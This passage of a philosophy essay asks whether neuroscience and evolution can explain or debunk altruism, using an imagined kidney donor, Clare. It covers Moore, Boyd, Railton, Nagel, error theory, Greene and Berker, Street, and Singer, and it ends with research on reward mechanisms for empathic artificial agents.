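The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define goodness in natural terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives a modern version of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

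1. If "good" meant the same as a natural term such as "pleasant", anyone who understood both words would know that pleasant things are good, just as anyone who understands "bachelor" knows that bachelors are unmarried.
2. But someone can understand both words and still sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, and the same is true of any other natural term.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any natural term.
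4. So goodness is not a natural property.

The argument applies to the boldest form of reductionism, which would define moral words in neural terms. Suppose a neuroscientist proposed that "Clare ought to donate" means that donating would activate her brain's valuation system more than any of her other options. Anyone could understand this and still ask whether she ought to choose the option that activates it most. For a drug addict, that option might be another dose. So the proposal is a poor account of what "ought" means.

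However, Moore's last step does not follow. Before chemists analysed water, people could understand the word and still wonder what water was made of. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but name the same substance, and "good" might likewise name a natural property without meaning the same as any scientific term. Most philosophers therefore now think Moore's argument works at best against claims about meaning. Some doubt that it works even against those, because a correct definition need not be obvious, and the failure of a few definitions does not show that all would fail.

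In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) defends a view of this kind. He holds that moral statements are true or false largely regardless of what anyone thinks, and that people can learn which are true by combining ordinary moral reasoning with evidence about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares goodness on this view to health. Nobody can see health directly, but doctors know its causes, such as food, and its effects, such as energy and a long life. Similarly, honesty and pleasure may contribute to goodness, and peace may result from it.

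Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, also argues that facts about value can help explain what people believe and do. He starts with what is good for one person, using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels terrible and does not realise he is dehydrated. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him whether he knows it or not. For Railton, acting rightly then means giving equal weight to what is good for each person.

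Clare's claim is true on Railton's account. A fully informed version of the patient would want him to have the kidney, while a fully informed Clare, thinking only of herself, might prefer to keep it. But he stands to gain years of life, and she will probably lose only a few weeks and a little safety, so giving their interests equal weight favours donation. Most of the facts that make her claim true concern his body and his future, so they would appear in a complete description of the world but not in a description of her brain.

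In *Reductionism in Ethics*, Heathwood (2013) defines ethical reductionism as the view that moral facts are identical to facts of another kind. A reductionist about morality therefore doesn't have to reduce it to neuroscience.

Boyd has to explain how the word "good" comes to name a particular natural property. He says it names whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word. In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this answer by imagining a planet where people use moral words to praise, blame and guide action, as we do, but a different property regulates their use. If that property is loyalty to one's community, people there might say that Clare ought to keep her kidney in case a neighbour needs it. On Boyd's theory, their "ought" names a different property from hers, so they are not really disagreeing with her, though they plainly seem to be. Some philosophers reply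 that intuitions about imaginary planets are too unstable to decide the question.

A more serious difficulty for Railton is whether moral facts give everyone a reason to act. He assumes that a person's reasons for action depend only on self-interest, so Clare's brother could agree that donating is right and still have no reason to do it. Railton accepts this, and his defenders add that most people care about others, so moral facts usually give them reasons. But when Clare says she ought to help, she may mean that she has a reason to help that doesn't depend on what she cares about.

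### Are reasons a different kind of explanation from causes?

Clare answered her brother by giving a reason. According to some philosophers, this answers a different kind of question from the one neuroscientists ask:

1. To explain an act by the agent's reasons is to show what, as she saw it, made the act worth doing.
2. To explain an act by its causes is to show how earlier events produced it.
3. An account of how earlier events produced an act need not show what made it seem worth doing.
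4. So a complete causal account of Clare's donation could leave out her reasons.

Donald Davidson gave the best-known reply in 1963. Suppose Clare wants both to save the patient and to impress her brother. Either desire would make donating seem worthwhile, but she may be acting on only one. If so, the most natural explanation is that only that desire caused her to act, which would mean that reasons can be causes. Batson's experiments depend on this assumption, since he was trying to find out which motive caused people to help. A causal account that included Clare's beliefs and desires would therefore include her reasons, but identifying them from a list of firing neurons would require working out which activity corresponded to which belief or desire.

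Davidson's reply leaves open whether the reason that moved someone was a good one. The Agonist compares this to thinking in general, where explaining how humans acquired the ability to think would not settle what counts as correct reasoning. Similarly, an engineer could trace every current in two calculators, one that displays 56 for seven times eight and one that displays 54, but would still need arithmetic to know which answer was right.

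In biology, a part's function is roughly what it does that helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. A reductionist may say that natural selection gives brains a function much as designers give calculators one, so a brain, like a calculator, is faulty if it fails to perform its function. By that standard, Clare's donation looks more like a malfunction than her brother's indifference does, but this gives us no reason to think that he judged better.

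### Thomas Nagel's argument

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that other people's interests give us reasons to help them whether or not we already want to. *Nagel's Internalism* reports his definition of pure altruism as one person's interest directly influencing another's actions, simply because that interest itself provides a reason to act. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains the central idea through the familiar question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Nagel's example is someone tormenting a stranger, but the argument can be adapted to Clare:

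1. If Clare's kidneys failed, she would think that a healthy stranger had some reason to help her.
2. To that stranger, Clare would be just another person, so she must think her need provides a reason because it is a person's need, not because it is hers.
3. The patient is a person too, as real as she is.
4. So Clare must accept that his need gives her a reason to help him, even if she has no desire to.

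Nagel's argument depends on a distinction between subjective and objective reasons. If everyone has a subjective reason to promote her own happiness, Clare has a reason to promote hers and the patient has a reason to promote his. If everyone has an objective reason to promote any person's happiness, Clare and the patient each have a reason to promote both hers and his. Nagel argued that anyone who recognises only subjective reasons fails to see herself as one person among others who are equally real.

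The argument is strongest against people who expect strangers to help them but see no reason to help strangers. Someone who expects no help can escape it. Victims of torment usually feel resentment, and on Nagel's view, in resenting their tormentor they assume that he has a reason to stop. But few kidney patients resent everyone with two healthy kidneys. A consistent egoist could even say that his own tormentor had no reason to stop, however much he wanted the torment to end. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments from Nagel's work for the claim that everyone has a reason to end my pain, and concluded that all but one fail.

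Nagel later weakened his conclusion, accepting in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some reasons belong only to the person who has them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to do so, but this need not give anyone else a reason to help him. Nagel still held that suffering is "a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer". On this view, the patient's suffering gives Clare a reason to donate, but she may also give extra weight to plans of her own that surgery would ruin. His greater need for the kidney would then not settle whether she ought to give it to him.

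Korsgaard explains differently why the patient's suffering matters to Clare. In her view, it is bad for him, and his reason to end it becomes one they can share because of how they relate to each other as people. The suffering need not also be bad in itself, as a fact that would exist without anyone to care about it. This avoids adding mysterious facts to nature, but Korsgaard still has to explain why Clare's brother must share reasons with a man he will never meet.

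### Does recognising someone's need move anyone?

Followers of Hume object that even if Clare accepted every step of Nagel's argument, she would not help unless she had a desire that helping would satisfy.

Nagel agreed that people who act intentionally want what they are trying to achieve. But he argued that this can be true simply because some consideration moved them to act. Philippa Foot, who endorsed the argument, gave the example of a man who shops today because he would otherwise be hungry tomorrow. He wants to avoid hunger, but saying so may only be another way of saying that the thought of being hungry tomorrow moved him to shop. Similarly, once the patient's need had moved Clare to act, it would be true that she wanted him to live, but she might not have wanted this beforehand.

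Pigden replies in *A Niggle at Nagel* that this refutes at most one poor argument for Hume's view. If Clare acts to save the patient, it follows that she wants to save him, but her desire could still be a cause of her action. Similarly, if a man is sunburnt, it follows that he has been exposed to the sun, and the sun still caused the burn. Nagel has shown how a belief might move someone without a prior desire, but not that this ever happens.

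The Humean explanation of why Clare donates and her brother does not is simple. Both know that the patient is real and needs a kidney, but only she cares about strangers. Nagel could say that her brother is irrational or has not fully grasped that the patient is real. But if the only evidence for this is that he isn't moved, Nagel's claim would be true merely by definition. Pigden thinks a person can be callous without making any mistake. The research on psychopathy fits this view fairly well but does not settle the matter, because a moral judgement might create a desire in most people but not in others.

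Even if Hume was right about motivation, Nagel could still be right about reasons. *Empirical and Rational Normativity* separates Hume's claim that only desires motivate people from his claim that only desires can be the source of moral distinctions. Clare's brother may be unwilling to donate because he has no desire to help strangers, but it does not follow that he has no reason to donate. Similarly, a man who does not care about evidence may still have a reason to believe his test results.

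### The error theorist's view

Some philosophers conclude that moral claims are simply false. On this view, called error theory, people who make moral judgements are claiming an authority that does not exist. Richard Joyce's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, can be applied to Clare:

1. In saying that she ought to help, Clare claims to have a reason to help whatever she happens to want.
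2. All facts are natural facts.
3. No natural fact gives everyone a reason to act regardless of what they want.
4. So it is false that Clare ought to help.

Clare would still be right that the patient needs the kidney more. She would not have to cancel the operation, because she wants him to live and can act on that desire. For the error theorist, a complete causal account would leave nothing out, because it would explain why people believe in moral authority and no such authority exists. This view of the world is simpler than Nagel's or Boyd's.

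Railton would reject the claim that morality must give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. When people learned that whales are not fish, they corrected their idea of a whale rather than concluding that whales did not exist. Perhaps we should correct our idea of morality in the same way. Whether the result would still be morality depends on how central such reasons are to it, and philosophers disagree about that.

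Nagel would reject the error theorist's claim that no fact gives people reasons regardless of what they want. One point in his favour is that, if that claim is true, the evidence for error theory gives people who would prefer not to believe the theory no reason to believe it. Some error theorists accept this consequence, but it makes their view awkward to argue for.

Brain research cannot show which of these positions is correct. Nagel, Railton and an error theorist could agree about every event in Clare's brain and still disagree about whether she ought to donate, because they disagree about what a moral claim commits her to and what kinds of reasons there are.

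### Whether neural detail is the right level

Even to explain why Clare acted, neural detail may not be the best choice. Something is multiply realisable if physically different systems can have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of health, since an alien with a very different body could be just as healthy as a human. Moral reasons may be like this too:

1. People whose brains work differently in detail could all help someone because "he needs it more". So perhaps could an alien with no neurons, or a machine with no brain.
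2. A general explanation of why those who hold this reason tend to help should mention something they have in common.
3. They have the reason in common, but not the neural detail.
4. So the general explanation should mention the reason and leave out the neural detail.

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam gave the example of a square peg that will not go through a round hole slightly narrower than the peg's diagonal. The shapes and sizes of the peg and hole explain this better than a list of the positions of every atom in the peg and the board, because they show that any rigid peg of that shape and size would get stuck.

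Reductionists can reply that physicists explain temperature differently in a gas and in a vacuum filled with radiation. Neuroscientists could likewise explain how humans hold a moral reason without explaining how aliens would. This reply is reasonable if human brains are similar enough. But if donors who share a reason differ in the relevant neural detail, the explanation would have to be narrower still, perhaps covering only one person.

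The right level of explanation also depends on what one wants to explain. Brain damage explains the reduced effort of Lockwood's patients better than any reason they might give. But suppose Clare would cancel her donation if she learned that the recipient had recovered. We can predict this from her reason for donating, which is that he needs the kidney more than she does. A neuroscientist could predict it from her brain activity only by knowing how her brain would respond to the news. To find out whether he does need the kidney more, the transplant centre has to examine him rather than her brain.

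## Does explaining concern for strangers weaken or support it?

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Anyone who can save the child by wading in ought to do so, even if it means getting muddy. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards children dying of poverty abroad. Bauer (2025), in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)*, quotes Singer's later account of putting the case to his students. They agreed unanimously that they would have to rescue the child, even if they missed a class and other people were walking past without helping. Singer's argument runs roughly as follows:

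1. It is bad when people suffer or die for lack of food or medical care.
2. If someone can prevent something bad without giving up anything comparably important, she ought to do it.
3. Many people could prevent some of this suffering by giving money to an aid charity.
4. So they ought to give it.

The argument does not mention distance, because Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference. Yet many people who would condemn a man for walking past the pond would not condemn him for throwing away an appeal from Oxfam. The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks evolution explains this difference. According to a report by the Association for Psychological Science on one of his talks, a stronger urge to help people nearby is one of several responses that helped our ancestors survive. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) adds that we did not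 evolve for a world in which we can save a distant stranger at very little cost.

This explanation is the start of a debunking argument, which is meant to show that a belief loses its justification because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. Greene argues against the belief that we owe less to people far away. In Giving What We Can's podcast *Joshua Greene* (2021), he said that we should "climb that evolutionary ladder but then kick it away" and give everyone the regard our ancestors kept for their own tribe. But concern for strangers has causes too, so a similar argument might undermine it.

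### Does distance itself make a difference?

Greene and his student Jay Musen tested whether people think distance affects their obligations. In the experiment, which Greene describes in *Moral Tribes* (2013), some participants imagined being on holiday in a poor country when a typhoon struck, and being able to help by donating to the relief effort. Others imagined being at home while a friend on the same holiday showed them the damage by live video, and being able to donate online. Of those who imagined being there, 68 per cent said they would have an obligation to help, compared with 34 per cent of those who imagined being at home.

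The live video was meant to give both groups the same information, but the two situations still differ in more than distance. The person at home has a friend on the spot who could help instead, and the person on holiday may feel she owes something to her hosts. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013), point out that we tend to have more direct information about people near us, that they more often belong to our group, and that we can help them more effectively. In five experiments that separated distance from such factors, distance did not affect people's sense of obligation.

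Bauer's post reports a survey by two of his students, Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel, who asked 630 people whether they would give a kidney, or a third of their income for two years, to save a child. People were about as willing to help a child elsewhere in their federal state as one in their own neighbourhood, but less willing to help one in a distant, poorer country. Distance may not explain this drop, since a foreign child also belongs to a different nation. The reported answers also concern what people said they would do, not what they think they ought to do.

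The other result comes from an experiment that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, about harming rather than helping. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to kill a man on a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. About a third approved of pushing him, whether by hand (31 per cent) or with a pole (33 per cent). If a switch dropped him through a trapdoor instead, 59 per cent approved when the switch was beside him and 63 per cent when it was somewhere else. Approval was much lower for pushing, but the distance of the switch had no significant effect.

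So the typhoon experiment is weak evidence that people's judgements depend on distance itself. This matters for the debunking argument because some of the alternative explanations involve morally relevant factors. If people feel less obliged to help distant strangers because they doubt the help will arrive, they are responding to something that should affect their judgement.

### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

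Suppose, however, that distance does influence people. Greene could then argue:

1. Distance influences people's judgements about whom they must help.
2. Distance is morally irrelevant.
3. So those judgements are partly unreliable.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, discusses an argument of this form about trolley problems. Greene had proposed that emotional processes drive the judgement that it is wrong to push the man, while reasoning drives the judgement that it is right to save the greater number. Berker objects that this finding about the brain plays no part in the argument, because the conclusion follows just as well without any mention of emotion. The conclusion depends instead on a judgement about which features are morally relevant, and philosophers make that judgement without experiments. Singer, for example, rejected the moral relevance of distance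 about twenty years before anyone used functional MRI.

Berker also considers whether Greene could do without this judgement. Many philosophers think emotions help people recognise what matters, so Greene can't simply assume that emotions make a belief unreliable. Evolution shaped our ability to do mathematics, so he can't simply assume that an evolved belief is unreliable either. Berker allows that brain research might suggest where to look for a mistake, much as a friend might suggest a theorem for a mathematician to try in a proof. But the mathematician's justification would be the proof itself, if it works, rather than her friend's suggestion.

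Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise that no experiment can establish, but says that science still contributes to it. He compares it to an argument about the death penalty. Research indicates that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we must also assume that race ought to be irrelevant, but that doesn't make the research useless. Greene also says that his argument rests on psychology in general, and that brain scans are only one source of support for it.

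Greene is right that psychology can matter to an ethical argument, as the research on distance shows. If Nagel and Waldmann's results hold up, they undermine Greene's argument about distant strangers without anyone changing their mind about what is morally relevant. Berker is right about brain scans, since the argument is the same whichever brain region produces the judgement. Greene and Berker disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Roskies (2018) points out that everyone in this debate accepts that neuroscience does not lead directly to an ethical conclusion, and that one remaining question is whether Greene's moral premise is true.

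Another problem is that if distance is irrelevant, it follows only that we should treat a nearby child and a distant one alike, which someone could do by helping neither. Singer's conclusion that we should help both also depends on the judgement that we must save the child in the pond. On Greene's account, that judgement is itself an evolved emotional response.

Greene could answer that quick emotional responses are reliable for familiar problems. He compares the moral brain to a camera whose automatic settings suit ordinary photographs but not unusual ones. Trial and error, including our ancestors' experience, has prepared us for a child in trouble nearby but not for global poverty. Greene's *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014) later made a fuller case that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act ultimately matter. Lott's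 *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science* argues that none of this justifies drawing ethical conclusions from cognitive science, and Dale's *Neurons and normativity* (2020) criticises the idea of unfamiliarity in particular. The main difficulty is that trial and error improves responses only by the standard used to select them, and natural selection kept the responses that left more descendants, which need not be the morally right ones.

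### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street turned this difficulty into a general argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her opponents are realists who believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children, for example, left more descendants than parents who did not.
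2. According to the realist, truths about value do not depend on what people value.
3. Either selection tended to lead people towards these truths or it did not.
4. If it did not, our values could match the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, so we have little reason to trust them.
5. If it did, the realist has to explain how. The obvious explanation is that recognising these truths helped our ancestors reproduce. But a simpler explanation is that caring for children produced more surviving children, whether or not their lives had any value independent of what people thought.
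6. So the realist must either accept that we probably know little about value or rely on a poor scientific explanation.

Street compares trusting our values without such an explanation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the boat's course, so that it could arrive only by luck.

The argument doesn't apply as easily to beliefs about the physical world. Someone who failed to see a cliff would probably leave fewer descendants, so selection favoured fairly accurate eyesight. But the belief that parents ought to feed their children is useful because it leads them to do so, and it would be just as useful if it were false.

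Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that what is valuable depends on what people value. Clare, the imagined kidney donor who said she ought to help, could therefore still be right if her own values support helping strangers. Richard Joyce goes further, using a similar argument to conclude that no moral judgement is justified.

Some realists reply that selection could have led people towards the truth without anyone recognising it. David Enoch suggests that survival is generally good. If so, selection for survival would have tended to produce roughly correct values. But Enoch has to assume that survival is good, which is the sort of belief Street questions.

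### An exception for impartial concern

De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to answer Street by finding a moral belief that natural selection cannot explain. Their article *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012) begins with a problem the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick never solved. Sidgwick thought reason requires each person both to pursue her own good over her whole life and to promote everyone's good. As a review in The Philosophers' Magazine explains, these principles will sometimes conflict. If Clare would be slightly better off keeping her kidney, but the patient would gain ten years of life by receiving it, Sidgwick could not say which principle she should follow.

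De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose three tests for a basic moral belief. It should seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should agree with it independently, and there should be no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or any other process that does not track the truth. They then argue:

1. Natural selection would lead people to favour themselves, their relatives and those who help them in return, whether or not they ought to.
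2. Selection would not favour the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because people who acted on it would help strangers at the expense of themselves and their families.
3. Selection did favour the ability to reason, which people can also use for purposes that do not help them reproduce. An ability that helped our ancestors count animals, for example, now lets mathematicians prove theorems about prime numbers.
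4. So the best explanation of the belief that everyone's good matters equally is that people recognised its truth by reasoning.
5. So when this belief conflicts with self-interest or partiality, we have more reason to trust it.

The evolutionary models give the claim about selection some support, since none of them favours treating an outsider's good as equal to one's own.

The comparison with mathematics is less convincing. Mathematical reasoning has an independent check, because bridges built on false arithmetic fall down. No comparable check settles whether strangers matter as much as one's own children. The argument also does poorly on the test of agreement, since many careful thinkers believe that parents should give their children priority. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, finds utilitarian reasons more stable than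 egoistic ones but, given disagreement among peers, argues for a more sceptical position.

### Kahane's reply

The philosopher Guy Kahane replied in *Evolution and impartiality* (2014) that the argument is self-defeating. The principle that everyone's good matters equally does not specify what is good for anyone. To derive a duty to relieve suffering from it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer also need the belief that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since an animal indifferent to its injuries would soon die.

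Kahane therefore presents them with a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Clare could then be impartial between herself and the patient but have no reason to think that either one's suffering mattered. If that belief can be defended despite its evolutionary origin, a similar defence might save partiality. For example, a realist who follows Enoch in assuming that survival is good can hardly object when a parent assumes that her own child has a special claim on her. Kahane advises utilitarians not to use evolutionary debunking arguments at all.

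The most promising reply is that we know from experience that suffering is bad. Evolution explains why people feel agony, but someone in agony does not need a theory of evolution or ethics to find it bad. A mother may say she knows just as directly, from her love, that her child matters more than other children. But the cases differ, because the badness of pain could lie in the feeling itself, while the child's greater importance would be a fact about something outside the mother's feeling. We would then know from experience that suffering is bad, and by reasoning that it is no less bad when it happens to a stranger.

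This defence is coherent, but it depends on a controversial claim about what people can learn by introspection. A follower of Street would say that finding pain bad is just one more attitude that evolution gave us. Kahane's reply therefore makes the argument harder to defend but doesn't refute it.

### By-products and culture

Natural selection could explain impartial concern without directly favouring it. If parental care makes people respond to any helpless person, their concern for strangers is a by-product that would exist whether or not strangers mattered. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also think impartial concern is a by-product, but of reasoning. Calling it a by-product therefore does not settle whether it is justified.

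They can reasonably reply that tracing concern for strangers to parental care explains a feeling and not a principle. It may explain why a passer-by wades into the pond, but people who feel for a stranger's child rarely conclude that the child's welfare matters as much as their own child's. The kidney donors who strongly endorsed impartial beneficence held a belief much more general than an urge to comfort someone in distress would produce.

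Culture can explain the principle of impartiality as well as the feeling of concern for strangers. The teaching that all people matter equally could spread because it attracted followers to a religion that seeks converts in every nation, or because it made cooperation easier in a society that trades with outsiders, without anyone recognising a moral truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's own test rules out beliefs produced by any process that does not track the truth, so this cultural explanation would count against impartiality just as a biological one would.

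They could point out that similar ideas appeared in widely separated places. Mozi taught impartial care in ancient China, and the Stoics in Greece and Rome thought of all human beings as fellow citizens. This is some evidence that reason played a role, because people who think carefully about the same question may reach the same answer. But Mozi and the Stoics both lived in times of large states and frequent wars, which may have encouraged such teachings for other reasons. Modern evidence is also hard to interpret. Effective altruists did better than other people on several tests of reasoning, but many of them have also read Singer, so their reasoning ability may not be what explains their concern for strangers.

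### How a successful explanation would matter morally

If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, the case for altruism toward strangers is stronger if biology can't explain it. The harder it is to explain impartial concern by kin selection, reciprocity or group competition, the more plausible it is that people reached it by reasoning. But a complete evolutionary or cultural explanation that worked equally well whether or not strangers mattered would remove impartiality's supposed advantage over egoism. Clare would then have less reason to trust her belief that she ought to donate when it conflicted with a belief that she should put herself first.

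This would not derive an "ought" from an "is" alone, because the argument also has a premise about when beliefs are justified. Nor would it show that Clare's belief was false. Someone who learns that he believes a storm is coming only because of a coin toss has lost his reason for the belief, but the storm may still come. And if Clare simply wants the patient to live, a debunking argument gives her no reason to stop wanting it, because the argument applies to beliefs and a desire is not true or false.

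Only some scientific explanations would have even this effect. To undermine the belief, an explanation would have to show that the belief's causes would have produced it even if it were false. A full account of how a donor's amygdala and cingulate cortex respond to a stranger's need would not show this.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that because selection did not favour impartial concern, reason best explains it. This is the weakest step in their argument. Many beliefs reduce people's chances of having children without being products of reason. Some religious communities, for example, have taught that everyone should be celibate. Natural selection would hardly favour that belief, but this is no evidence that it is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need to show that reasoning explains belief in impartiality better than culture does. Historians could help by finding out whether the belief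 tends to appear wherever people argue freely about ethics, or mainly where trade, conquest or a missionary religion has given them another reason to adopt it.

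## Using these accounts to build artificial agents that value others

An engineer who wants a machine to care about strangers has to specify what it should detect, what should then change inside it, and why that change should lead it to help. She can't get these steps just from knowing that oxytocin promotes bonding or that the insula responds to other people's pain. Building such a machine is therefore a hard test of any proposed mechanism for altruism, because any step missing from the explanation will also be missing from the program.

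If a machine passes the test, its mechanism is sufficient to produce helping. Human altruism may still work differently, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

Most attempts use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that determines which outcomes the system learns to seek or avoid. A rule such as "gain a point whenever someone is better off" works only if the system can detect when someone is better off.

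### Byrnes's theory of social instincts

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks evolution had to solve the same problem, and he proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, acquires its knowledge during a person's life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that act as the brain's reward function, making food pleasant and injury unpleasant.

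Suppose a woman hears that her friend has failed an exam, and feels bad for him. Her idea of failing an exam is a pattern of activity that her cortex learned, and no gene could specify in advance which neurons would represent it. Yet a fixed circuit in her steering system has to respond to it. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and his solution has four parts:

1. **Innate detectors.** Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).
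2. **Predictors.** Other circuits learn which thoughts go with an innate reaction, and can then trigger the reaction themselves. This is why someone may shudder on being told that there is a spider behind her. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can switch on the flag.
3. **Control of attention and learning.** The steering system draws attention to whatever set off a detector, and lets each predictor learn only at relevant moments. Someone who notices a spider while daydreaming about a singer therefore learns to fear spiders and not the singer.
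4. **A brief simulation.** One predictor has learned from the woman's own experience which feelings go with displeasure. When the flag comes on, she stops attending to her own body for a fraction of a second, and her cortex represents the feelings she attributes to her friend. The predictor responds as it would to her own feelings, while the flag marks the response as being about someone else. The predictor isn't learning at that moment, so it does not learn to ignore other people's feelings.

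The steering system then converts this response into reward. Byrnes draws a circuit diagram and gives no equation, but the circuit amounts roughly to

reward = f × a × p

Here p is the pleasure or displeasure the other person seems to feel, a is how much the encounter seems to matter, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If p is −8 for the friend, a is 0.5 and f is 1, the woman's reward is −4, and she can raise it by cheering him up. If he were an enemy, with an f of −1, the same displeasure would give her a reward of +4.

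In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes divides these rewards into four kinds, based on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the one receiving the reward.

| | He is not thinking about her | He is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval reward: she wants him to like and admire her |
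| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight with him |

Byrnes thinks sympathy reward also influences moral reasoning by making principles such as preventing suffering more appealing. The latest version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, appeared in May 2026. It keeps the two systems and the symbol grounding problem, and Byrnes still describes his answer as a sketch.

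### Which parts have evidence

Byrnes is very confident about the two systems, the innate detectors and the predictors. He is fairly confident about the control of attention and the brief simulation, and much less sure of the circuit that produces compassion and spite. The evidence broadly matches this ranking. Neuroscientists have long studied innate reactions in the brainstem and hypothalamus, and learning about threats in the amygdala. But some psychologists think infants are born with some concepts, such as those of an object or an agent, and they would dispute his claim that the cortex learns everything from scratch.

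Nobody has found the flag, but Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, which is also part of the system that Preston thinks makes rats approach pups. Byrnes suggests finding the cells that detect faces, tracing where they send their signals, and studying each of those places. He is also unsure where the brain distinguishes friends from enemies.

The experiments on football fans and on rats that freed only some strangers fit a circuit that treats friends and enemies differently, but both results could be explained without Byrnes's version of it. He acknowledges that a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding without needing to simulate the other rat's feelings.

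### Does empathy arise by default?

If the neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge is right, the brain needs no such circuit. He argued in 2023 that a learning system can't experience every possible situation, so it has to estimate the reward of a new one from the rewards of similar ones. Being hugged and seeing someone else hugged are similar in many ways, so the system should assign some of the value of the first to the second. On this view, empathy begins as a natural mistake in these estimates, which evolution can then strengthen or suppress. Artificial agents that learn this way might therefore develop some empathy without being designed to.

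Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon correct the mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but someone who has tasted both can easily like one and dislike the other. Similarly, a person who enjoys eating tofu but tastes nothing when his friend Ahmed eats it will learn to value only his own meals. Byrnes accepts that a baby's feelings may spill over briefly, and that thoughts of one's own happiness and Ahmed's still share some neurons. But he thinks this overlap motivates people only if another mechanism, like the one in his theory, prevents learning from correcting it.

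One reader suggested that such a mechanism might be unnecessary in very social animals, because their young depend so heavily on others that they benefit from caring about them. Byrnes answered that people abandon habits that stop being useful. He learned as a child that he was not allowed to drive, but began driving without hesitation once he was old enough. Similarly, if children learned to care about others only because they needed their parents, that concern should fade once they became independent.

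Yoshida and Man (2025) provide some evidence on this dispute in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They simulated an agent that could fetch food and either eat it or carry it to a trapped partner. The agent was rewarded for reducing its "drive", a measure of how far its energy was from the ideal level. It could observe an outward expression of the partner's energy, and learned to interpret this from how its own energy affected its own expression.

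When the agent received this information but its reward depended only on its own energy, the pair survived for an average of 342 steps. In another version, Yoshida and Man also added the partner's estimated need to the agent's drive:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The pair then survived for 2,812 steps. The first result favours Byrnes, because the agent used what it had learned about itself to understand its partner and still didn't help. However, the agent received information about its partner through a separate input, which made it easy to distinguish from information about itself, so this didn't fully test Millidge's argument. The second result is less surprising, since Yoshida and Man had written concern for the partner into the agent's reward.

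### Agents that rescue others

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, based an agent more closely on the brain. The agent changed from green to red whenever it was in danger, so it learned to associate red with its own negative state. Seeing another agent turn red then activated the same simulated "emotional" neurons, which reduced its simulated dopamine. Rescuing the other agent turned that agent green again and restored the first agent's dopamine, which counted as reward.

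The agent also earned 10 points for its own task and lost 1 point for every step. Zhao and colleagues varied its empathy by inhibiting some of the emotional neurons. Once training had settled, the agent made a rescue in every episode at 95 per cent empathy, in five to nine episodes out of ten at 70 per cent, and in none at 20 per cent or less. Zhao and colleagues gave the empathy reward a large weight so that rescue would come first, although they describe the altruism as spontaneous.

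They also tested the design in a game in which three agents could clear ten snowdrifts. Each time a drift was cleared, every agent gained 6 points and the agent that cleared it lost 4. The empathic agents cleared an average of 8.5 drifts, compared with 4.3 for ordinary reinforcement learners and 6.7 for agents trained to share their rewards. An agent that clears a drift still makes a net gain of 2 points, so the game is more a test of whether agents leave the work to others than of whether they will make a sacrifice.

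The same laboratory then based an experiment on an old Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a reward for reaching a goal quickly, an empathy reward, and a penalty for irreversible damage. The agent could fall into a vat itself, and it used what it learned from being trapped to estimate how bad another's situation was.

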